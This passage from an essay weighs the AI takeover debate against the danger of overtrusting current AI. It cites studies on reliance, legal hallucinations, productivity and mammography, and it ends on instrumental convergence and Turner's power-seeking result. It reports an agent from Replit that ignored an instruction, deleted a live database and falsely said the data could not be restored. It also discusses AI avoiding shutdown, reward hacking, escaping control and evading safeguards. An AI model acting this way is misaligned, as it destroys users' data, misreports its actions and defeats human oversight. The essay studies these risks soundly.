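Scott Alexander and his colleagues answered six of these claims in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The project also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses humans. Its members expected recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years, and most of their disagreements with Narayanan and Kapoor follow from that expectation.

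A reply to Narayanan and Kapoor argues that they looked for AI adoption in the wrong places, because hospitals and courts are cautious but the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study that found 76 per cent of doctors using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. It also describes how Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours after an update. The company briefly withdrew Grok and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions. The episode gives some reason to doubt that firms will test a system carefully before they give it a larger role.

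The figures for doctors and lawyers are weaker evidence. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan for mistakes still decides on the treatment, so AI use can spread quickly without giving AI more authority. The project's better point is that its scenario depends on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready. If self-improvement happens there, slow change in hospitals and factories won't matter much.

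Alexander and his colleagues also doubt that the slow progress of self-driving cars reveals a fixed limit. They argue that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so the cars needed decades because AI learned inefficiently from its data, and that may improve. A reader's comment on the post weakens the comparison somewhat, since people may rely on evolved skills when they learn to drive. But the comparison still shows that learning to drive doesn't inherently require two decades of practice on the roads. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that automation of AI research will increase gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees, but warns that a gradual increase can still be dangerously steep.

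On superintelligence, the reply borrows from a half-serious 2017 paper that used the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define. A long thin snake might or might not be bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. Similarly, people can argue about whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but not about whether he was cleverer than a tree shrew. This comparison refutes the claim that superintelligence makes no sense, but it is weaker against the claim that people with AI tools will keep up, which depends on how many tasks turn out to be like chess. Alexander and his colleagues reply that records keep falling. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed to mark the limit of forecasting, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock's "superforecasters" later beat them.

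The project agrees that controls like audits and limited permissions are useful, and thinks they could provide valuable time while AI is near human level. For AI beyond that level, it compares the problem to espionage. The CIA has excellent computer security but still has to worry about whether its own employees are Russian spies, because an able insider working for the other side can find ways around the rules. The comparison is good, but it assumes an AI that is both hostile and more resourceful than the people guarding it. The project concedes that ordinary controls might work indefinitely if AI never gets that far.

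The AI Futures Project's reply is most convincing on what Narayanan and Kapoor call speculative risk. They put catastrophic misalignment in this category because the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the matter. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasters are guessing about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter at 40 per cent or more. Some of the harms that Narayanan and Kapoor want to put first, such as the erosion of social trust, are also hard to predict. Being very unsure whether something is dangerous doesn't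 justify acting as if it were safe. In early March 2020, for example, the prediction of a global pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions, and it would have been a mistake to wait for proof.

Finally, Alexander and his colleagues object to putting off planning for the more distant future. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have planned for electricity or computers. Alexander's group replies that people often wish earlier generations had acted on slow problems, such as antibiotic resistance, and that a danger 50 years away would still threaten their own children. This is a reason not to refuse to prepare, but it doesn't address the worry that preparations made too early will be the wrong ones.

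Both sides want companies to disclose more about their systems and report incidents, and both want legal protection for whistleblowers. The project's members call Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". The two sides disagree about measures that help against one danger but worsen another. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restricting who can have powerful AI would concentrate power in a few companies, while the project's members fear what an uncontrolled system could do.

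### The condition added in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so an AI could not escape those limits by improving its own design. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said the normal technology framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones.

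Narayanan was not very worried about AI that improves itself. A company that announced self-improvement might only mean that a program had tried thousands of small changes to a model and kept the ones that helped. At the other extreme, it might mean that AI had replaced the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. Narayanan argued that even this would not automatically produce superintelligence, because other steps limit progress. For example, testing a new treatment often takes thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, however clever its inventor is.

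Clinical trials would limit how fast AI could cure cancer, but they would do little to limit a takeover. An AI that broke into computer systems and copied itself would not need a regulator's approval. The main outside limits on it would be security, physical access and people's willingness to cooperate. Narayanan and Kapoor want to strengthen those defences, but the length of a drug trial is no guide to whether they would hold.

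Narayanan also thought AI was far from matching the great creative leaps of human science, because it does best on tasks with answers that are easy to check. That judgement already looks outdated. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. Mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check, so his distinction between kinds of task may still hold, but finding the proofs took more ingenuity than he thought the models had.

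Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Responding in September, Narayanan said he did not think this brought an intelligence explosion close. He expected people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, and he welcomed the resulting delay because it would give them points at which to oversee the whole process. But they could lose that oversight if AI built its own successors in a closed loop. He suggested that regulators focus on such loops and worry less about how much computing power a company uses.

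*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) announced a non-profit to study AI self-improvement. The Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL) will try to measure how close AI is to automating AI research. In the group's first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. Kapoor and his colleagues still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They describe alignment as one part of a broad set of defences, and want resilience, a society's ability to cope with shocks, to become central.

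This is a significant change from 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the speed of progress in AI methods was "not directly relevant" to its effects, which came from deployment. A closed loop inside a laboratory could be dangerous before the company released anything. They are still far more optimistic than Christiano about what such a loop would produce, but Narayanan now says it is where people could lose control.

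### Gaps in the basic argument

Slow institutions would matter less if the argument for expecting a takeover were itself flawed. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, listed gaps in that argument and described what the world would look like if each one mattered. She did not claim that the gaps were impossible to fill.

One gap in the argument for takeover is that "goal-directed" can describe very different systems. In theory, an agent could score every possible outcome and always choose the action it expects to score best. Under many scoring rules, such an agent would have a use for every resource it could get. No real system works like this, because the calculations would be impossible. Grace imagines a range of systems that starts with a thermostat. Further along is a thermostat that also opens the windows, and much further along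 is one that builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A program could tidy a house reliably by following a huge number of rules for different situations, without ever looking for new ways to make houses tidier. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in surprising ways, so customers may not pay for the more strongly goal-directed systems that would be dangerous.

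Companies have since built and sold many agents, which makes the more passive of the futures she described look less likely. But her distinction still applies to these agents, because one may work for hours on a piece of software without having any purpose that would lead it to seize a data centre. Many goals are also short-term. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to spend the afternoon raising money for better chess lessons. Christiano's account of reward hacking is a reason to fear that training will push agents towards more dangerous goals, but it needs evidence about what training produces.

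Grace also disputes the idea that an AI's values must match human values almost perfectly. People's values differ, and most people would not call it a catastrophe if someone with slightly different values had more influence over the future. So "human values" covers a range, and an AI's values might fall within it. Writers used to worry that a programmer listing everything people care about would forget something vital, such as the wish to avoid boredom. Modern systems learn from examples instead, and programs that learned to draw faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose.

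Grace's argument that small errors may be harmless is a good reply to people who think any error would be fatal. It is weaker against the possibility that an AI knows what people value but pursues something else, like Carlsmith's agent with its bananas. Grace acknowledges that if training produced a system that only pretended to share its trainers' values, its real values could be almost anything. Her argument can't rule out such large errors.

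She also questions whether being cleverer than a human would give an AI much power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence in modern America can order drinks from across the ocean. People get most of their power from what their society has accumulated and how it lets them cooperate. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century, worked on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would contribute a lot to some projects, but it would not outdo a whole society. It might also lack legal rights, allies and anyone's trust, and if it sold its work, its owners would probably keep the money.

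This is a strong objection to the idea that a single machine could take over soon after passing human level. The objection is weaker if a company runs a hundred thousand copies that share what they learn. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, and she accepts that they might take power in the long run. Her objections make a slow loss of control look more plausible than a sudden one, but the slower pace helps only if people use the extra time.

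### Could it kill everyone?

In a September 2026 post responding to Coxon's television interviews, the psychologist Gary Marcus said he did not believe that machines were trying to take over, or would be any time soon, though he thought superintelligence would presumably arrive eventually. Even if a superintelligence had the motive and nobody could unplug it, he argued, somebody would still have to explain how it would kill every human being, and he had never seen anyone do this with any sophistication. He complained that the people making the prediction were imagining a war between humans and machines without knowing how wars work, and that they constantly underestimated humans.

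Marcus thought Yudkowsky and Soares's book was the best attempt to justify the fear. He had reviewed it respectfully and still found it useful as a call to take AI risk seriously, but he found its account of how AI might extinguish humanity unconvincing. He also considered Coxon a good witness to what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic believed, but not an expert on how the rest of the world works, a distinction that news reports had often missed.

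Defenders of the book can reply that a person about to lose to a chess program can't say which moves will beat them. That is fair, but it assumes that the world resembles chess, where only skill matters. Killing all eight billion people, including those in remote places, is much harder than winning a game, and Marcus is right that a claim as strong as near-certain extinction needs more support than an analogy. His objection is much weaker against Carlsmith and Christiano, whose arguments do not depend on extinction, and in his title Marcus claims only that AI will not kill everyone by 2030.

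### Who benefits from the fear?

Marcus also thinks that a decade of warnings has made the AI companies richer, because venture capitalists put in billions more each time someone announces that AI will kill us all. Others have suggested that the fear also gives the companies authority. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology's "prophets" of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond everyone else's understanding, and that they now seem to believe it themselves. In his account, this belief in their own genius leads them to think AI must be terribly dangerous.

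In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis calls the extinction thesis an "ideological distraction" from the concentration of wealth and computing power in a few companies. He says the leading companies gain by posing as the only credible guardians of safety, which helps them avoid antitrust and privacy rules.

Some of this is plausible. Warnings of doom do make a product sound powerful, and a big company may prefer licences that only large firms can afford to laws that would break it up. But the critics mostly infer the companies' motive from the fact that they benefit. Investors also had more ordinary reasons to buy the companies' shares, such as fast-growing sales, and Marcus offers no way to separate the effect of the warnings from that of sales growth. Turing also voiced the fear before there were any AI companies to profit from it.

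If the critics are nevertheless right about the motives of AI companies, claims that rest on authority, such as Hubinger's estimate, deserve less weight. Ball's explanation is a reason for caution even about sincere insiders. People who already think AI will be enormously powerful are more likely to work on it, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. But the companies' motives don't affect whether training on flawed scores produces agents that resist correction, or whether Carlsmith's premises are true.

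The same goes for motives on the other side. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could find the normal-technology view convenient. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is still popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that it would be a mistake to dismiss belief in imminent superintelligence as the work of charlatans, however nice that would be, because the believers include pioneers of AI and people with impressive forecasting records. Their judgement deserves some weight, though less than a good argument would.

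As evidence against the fear, El Louadi writes that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described one. He says that AI has improved smoothly as companies have spent more on it, and that human researchers came up with every major new architecture between 2023 and 2025. He adds that yearly gains on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose almost fivefold.

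The test scores are poor evidence because they can't exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top. The smooth improvement doesn't settle much either, since the AI Futures Project expects a steep curve rather than a sudden jump. El Louadi's remark about who does the research was stronger when he made it in November 2025 than after Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading a quarter of the company's research work. For nearly all of the sixty years, no machine could do any AI research, so even someone who fully accepted Good's argument would not have expected an intelligence explosion until machines could.

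## The case that overestimating present AI is the more pressing danger

The argument that overestimating present AI is the more pressing danger is that people judge an AI system by how fluent it is and by the best things they have seen it do, so they give it authority it can't handle or stop checking its work. Its mistakes then go unnoticed until they hurt somebody, which is already happening.

Suppose a benefits office tries out a chatbot on a few letters from claimants. The replies are clear, polite and correct, so the manager lets it answer all the letters. After a month without complaints, she tells her staff to stop reading the replies before they go out. Some of the replies cite rules that don't exist. The claimants have no reason to doubt a letter from the benefits office, so they don't complain, and they give up money that the office owes them.

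Researchers can test each of the four steps on existing people and systems, which is an advantage over the takeover argument. But the steps only establish that overestimating AI does harm. Concluding that it is the more pressing danger requires another premise, either that a takeover is very unlikely or that harm today should count for more than a larger harm later.

### Who makes the argument

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) wrote in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that "deployed AI systems often do not work." From a public list of more than 800 incidents involving AI and other algorithms, they identified 283 between 2012 and 2021 in which a product's failure caused harm. Some products were meant to do the impossible, such as detect criminality from a person's appearance. Others had engineering faults or broke down in conditions their makers had not expected, and sometimes the seller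 had exaggerated what the product could do. In Michigan, a system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases. Brian Russell, whose case was one of them, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

A collection of failures can't show how often AI fails, because it leaves out the products that worked. Much of the software was also far simpler than a language model. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that many of the "intelligent" systems in public agencies ran on hand-written rules of thumb. But the cases show that institutions will give systems that work badly power over people's incomes and housing.

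Raji and colleagues also criticised other critics of AI, who they thought usually took it for granted that the software worked. They called the fear of losing control of a very intelligent system "extremely premature", because they thought it assumed that the industry could already get AI to carry out any clearly stated objective. Their doubts about what AI could do were reasonable in 2022, but systems now work for hours on software and find mathematical proofs. Their argument was doubtful even then, because the fear doesn't depend on AI doing as it is told. Reward hacking, for example, is a failure to do what developers wanted.

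A person can worry about both AI takeover and overestimating today's AI. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprinted Raji and colleagues' classification of failures and warned that false beliefs about what a system can do lead people to rely on it too much. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who is very worried about losing control of AI, chaired the report.

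The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They consider "artificial intelligence" a marketing term that lumps different technologies together, and they deny that language models understand anything. They see promises of salvation and warnings of doom as two versions of the same hype. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is less hostile to the technology and treats machine understanding as an open scientific question. Her main short-term worry in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a book for general readers, was that people would give AI systems too much autonomy without knowing their limits.

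Reliable AI would satisfy some of these writers more than others. Raji and colleagues want sellers to show that their products work, and Mitchell wants better tests of what systems understand, so a product that passed good tests would resolve most of their complaints. Bender and Hanna would still object to the ways companies use AI against workers and public services.

### Why people misjudge AI

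Somebody who can do university physics can almost certainly do primary-school arithmetic, so it makes sense to judge people's abilities from a few examples. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what happens when people judge language models in the same way. Each respondent guessed how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the guess. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

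For most pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change what people expected of the other. When people did revise their guesses, they did so fairly predictably, but the models' performance often didn't match their expectations. In one example, people saw Meta's Llama-2 correctly work out what share of extra income a household would spend. They became more confident that it could do a short sum with single-digit numbers, but it got the sum wrong.

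Vafa and colleagues then trained a program to predict how people would revise their guesses, and used it to score eight models. For a single answer, the score is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's confidence that it is right, and α sets how heavily wrong answers count. A model does well if people trust its right answers and doubt its wrong ones. With α at 1, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. With α at 99, which suits somebody who would use a model only if they were 99 per cent sure of it, GPT-4 came last. Vafa and colleagues concluded that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are costly.

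The study is poor evidence that a better model does more harm, though it is good evidence that people can't predict where a model will fail. At the high-stakes setting, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model 0.392, so the eight models were nearly level. The researchers also scaled the scores in a way that gives a model almost no credit for making fewer mistakes. The scores therefore mostly measure how much people doubt the wrong answers, and they imply that people would be a little over 60 per cent confident in the wrong answers of every model.

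People might still catch mistakes by reading each answer carefully. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 US participants in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Each participant saw a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probability that its answer was right, which users don't normally see.

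When people saw the models' ordinary explanations, they were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would rate the right answer higher about 59 or 60 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing and 75 to 78 for the models' internal probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes.

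The test was hard, because most participants lacked expertise in the subjects and the researchers had chosen questions that the models answered correctly only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. But people often consult a chatbot because they don't know the subject, and then they have little except its wording to judge the answer by.

Steyvers and colleagues had the models express different degrees of doubt, with phrases such as "I am not sure". In the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people judged more accurately how likely the answers were to be correct. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a limit to this remedy. A model's stated confidence can match its average error rate without showing which answers are wrong. If developers made such a model decline every doubtful question, it would also withhold many correct answers,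 and most leading models seldom decline.

### Programmers who felt faster

Experts can misjudge AI too, even in their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, with 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each on average, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20 per cent. In fact, the tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI.

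Sixteen people is a small sample, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent. The programmers had also worked on their projects for an average of five years, so AI may have helped them less than it would help a newcomer. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for other settings or later models.

The 19 per cent slowdown probably doesn't hold for current AI. In February METR (2026) published results from a second experiment, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original programmers took part again and were 18 per cent quicker with AI, while the new recruits were 4 per cent quicker. Either figure could be due to chance, but METR thinks the real benefit is probably larger, because the experiment missed the people and tasks that gain most from AI. Many programmers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work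 without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand.

A survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May suggests that people still overestimate how much AI helps them, but it doesn't show by how much. The typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI and to produce 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff, who knew about the first experiment, reported the smallest gains. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR knew of only one study that had compared felt and measured gains in the same people, its own from 2025.

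A team that produces more code than it can check does more damage than a programmer who only feels faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individuals were getting more done, but code review time, bugs per programmer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than the gains. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports figures from CircleCI, whose service builds and tests code automatically. Activity rose by 59 per cent, but the typical team's activity on the main version of its software fell by 7 per cent, and the share of successful builds reached a five-year low of 70.8 per cent. Neither company ran an experiment, so other changes may explain part of this, but the figures are still decent evidence that checking has fallen behind in software.

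### Invented cases in court

In 2023 two New York lawyers were representing a passenger who was suing the airline Avianca over an injury. Their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT and filed a document citing at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the decisions, the two defended them and supplied copies, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, partly because they had not admitted the mistake when questioned.

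Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, includes the case in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By late November 2026 it held 2,334, Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

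The total is still growing, but new cases have become less frequent. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, then 117 in the first seven or eight weeks of the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models. He also told Robert that he didn't think there were "that many cases, all things considered". The total is indeed small compared with the 633,000 civil cases pending in American federal courts alone in 2025.

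On the other hand, the database contains only the mistakes that a court noticed and wrote about, and invented cases are the easiest mistakes to notice. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants pointed out made-up quotations from court decisions in the other side's brief. The lawyer who filed the brief admitted using AI to revise it without checking the citations. He then submitted a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the courts had decided. A judge would need to read the decisions to find such errors.

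The system in the Avianca case was weak, but the harm came from the lawyers' failure to check its citations, which is quick and part of their job. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions in the database involve people representing themselves. Misplaced trust explains these cases better than it explains Avianca, since someone without legal training may not know that a chatbot can invent a case or where to look one up.

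People can also rely on AI without choosing to. A senior prosecutor in England cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The *Guardian*, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that it had come from an AI answer to an internet search. Specialised products do not prevent such errors either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who tested legal research tools that look up real documents before answering. The tools still gave false information 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

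Scientists make the same mistake, although they have reviewers and editors to catch it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that AI had invented 146,932 references in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint sites had caught only a fraction of such errors. An invented reference shows that neither the person who added it nor the people who were supposed to check it read the source, though it may do no harm if the claim it supports is true.

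### Medical advice and a deleted database

Bad medical advice can do more harm than a bad legal brief. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of how well language models help ordinary people make medical decisions. The models were good at identifying the likely condition when tested alone, but people who used them did no better than people who relied on other sources.

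If a model can identify a condition and its user still doesn't find out what it is, something is going wrong in the conversation. The user may describe the symptoms badly, or may ignore a correct suggestion, which would be trusting AI too little. So neither a plainly weak system nor simple overtrust explains the failure. But a health service would be overestimating the models if it concluded from how well they did alone that patients could safely rely on them. The study doesn't show that chatbots left people worse off. Newer models may be better at asking for details that a patient has left out, but that needs to be tested with patients.

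An AI agent's mistakes can do damage directly, without a person first acting on bad advice. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told it to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then produced a message saying that he couldn't restore the data, which was false, and he recovered it. Lemkin described the episode on X, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to separate the databases that agents use for development from live ones.

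The agent ignored a plain instruction, but the missing safeguard mattered more. The agent had the permissions to delete live data, so only its obedience protected the data. Following Narayanan and Kapoor's rule of least privilege would have prevented the loss even with an equally unreliable agent. Lemkin's own mistake, which the product made easy, was to treat a written request as a technical restriction.

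### What it costs to trust AI too little

Refusing to use a good AI system can also lead to deaths, so using AI as little as possible is not necessarily the safe policy. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, which included about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., *Lancet*, January 2026) reports the full results.

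One group in the trial had ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, an AI program gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist read most scans, two read those with the highest scores, and the program marked suspicious areas for them. Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent in the ordinary screening group, without raising more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the number of readings by 44 per cent.

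The trial doesn't prove that the program saved lives. Cancers diagnosed between screenings are often the dangerous ones, and women in the AI group had 12 per cent fewer of them, but that difference could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm. Still, a health service that rejected the program out of general suspicion of AI would probably find fewer cancers and use more of its radiologists' time.

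This delegation worked because the hospitals gave the program a narrow job and measured how well it did in ordinary use. A radiologist still read every scan. Epic's sepsis tool, by contrast, did badly once hospitals were using it. Trusting or distrusting all medical AI would therefore have been a mistake in one of these cases.

People who overrule AI don't always improve on it. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, participants usually gave the same answer as the model. When they gave a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Telling people to be more sceptical is therefore not enough, because they also need a way to tell which answers to doubt.

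AI has helped some people even in the courts, where it has become known for inventing cases. In *How courts are coping with a flood of AI generated lawsuits* (MIT Technology Review, 2026), a judge named Braswell said she had to be careful about errors in AI-assisted filings. But she generally found the arguments of people without lawyers easier to understand when they had used AI. Some of these people might otherwise have lost because nobody could follow their case. Nobody keeps a count of the arguments AI has clarified that could be compared with Charlotin's database of these litigants' invented citations.

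### Does the danger shrink as AI improves?

When AI improves, more of its errors may get through if people trust it more and check its work less carefully. Suppose a firm sends out 1,000 AI-written reports a year. One in ten contains a serious error, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of these, so ten bad reports get through. A better model cuts the error rate to 2 per cent, or 20 reports. If the reviewers stay as careful as before, two get through. If they relax and catch only 30 per cent, 14 get through, four more than with the old model.

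In this example, the firm misses fewer errors than before as long as its reviewers still catch more than half of the errors the AI makes. Once the error rate falls below 1 per cent, the firm misses fewer even if nobody reads the reports. So enough improvement outweighs carelessness if the firm keeps using AI for the same work. But a firm that trusts its model more might have it write 10,000 reports, or let it approve loans, where each mistake does more harm.

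The court figures suggest that in at least one area, improvement is outpacing the growth in use. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law students working at firms over the summer of 2026 said they used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. If use has grown as fast among everyone who files court documents, invented citations have fallen relative to use as well as in number. In software, however, incidents grew faster than output. This may be because a false citation now brings public embarrassment and a fine, so lawyers have a strong reason to check, whereas a programming team can accumulate bugs for months before anyone notices.

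Better models can also make checking harder. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found that newer models put more citations in each document and drew them from less familiar cases, which take longer to verify. The rate of invented citations also did not fall steadily from one OpenAI model to the next. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57 per cent of its citations, a higher rate than early versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI has since released several more models, so that figure is weak evidence of today's error rate, but it is a reason not to assume that a new model is better at everything.

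The safest checks don't depend on anyone staying suspicious. A program that looks up every citation works as well after a thousand correct documents as it did on the first, and an agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, however much its owner trusts it. The Free Law Project offers free tools for checking citations against court records, and Charlotin has also built a checker. These tools are very good at finding cases that don't exist. The Delaware brief needed a check of whether real cases supported what the lawyer said about them, which is much harder to automate.

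## Whether capable AI would seek power by default

An AI can hurt people by inventing court cases or deleting a database even if it has no purpose of its own, but a takeover requires AI systems that try to gain power. The main reason to expect such systems is instrumental convergence, which Carlsmith's fourth premise relies on.

The standard version of the argument comes from Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2012 that certain things would improve an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Later writers added power, which covers most of that list. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the argument as "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", meaning that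 even a robot built only to fetch coffee has a reason to stay in working order.

Bostrom also argues that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, people cannot infer a system's goals from its intelligence. They could still predict from instrumental convergence that it would tend to seek power, which could be dangerous.

### From useful to catastrophic

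The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds two claims in Bostrom's statement and adds a third that the takeover argument needs:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Thorstad uses money to show why none of these follows from the one before. Money would help him do many things he wants, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He does pursue money to some extent, in that he wants his employer to pay him every month. But wanting a salary is very different from wanting to rule the world, which most people would find unappealing even if they thought they could do it.

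An agent without scruples might also decide that power was not worth the trouble. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire might help him pursue his goals, but he is very unlikely to try to become one. He values the money less than the time it would take to earn it, and he might fail anyway. So anyone arguing that AI will pursue power has to consider what the AI would give up or risk in the attempt, as well as what the power would be worth to it.

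The step from pursuing power to disempowering humanity also depends on the AI having badly wrong goals. Like Grace, Thorstad thinks small errors may be harmless, and he gives the example of an AI that values people drinking green tea slightly too much. A dangerous AI would have to care very little about humans losing control, or care about something else enough to outweigh it.

### Counting the options

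The mathematical case for instrumental convergence starts from a simple choice. Suppose an agent comes to a fork and cannot turn back after choosing a path. The left path leads to outcome A, and the right path leads to a junction where the agent can pick B, C or D. Nobody knows what the agent wants, so each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite. There is then a three in four chance that the agent's favourite is B, C or D and that it will go right.

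Now suppose that A is permanent shutdown and the others are things the agent could do if it kept running. It would avoid shutdown three times in four without placing any special value on survival, because most of the things it might want require it to keep running. If it could do 99 different things by staying on, it would avoid shutdown 99 times in 100.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a much more general result. They worked with Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. An optimal agent chooses its moves so as to collect as much reward as possible. They defined the power of a state s as

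POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V* is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which they subtract because the agent has no control over where it already is. E is the average over the rewards the agent might turn out to have, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

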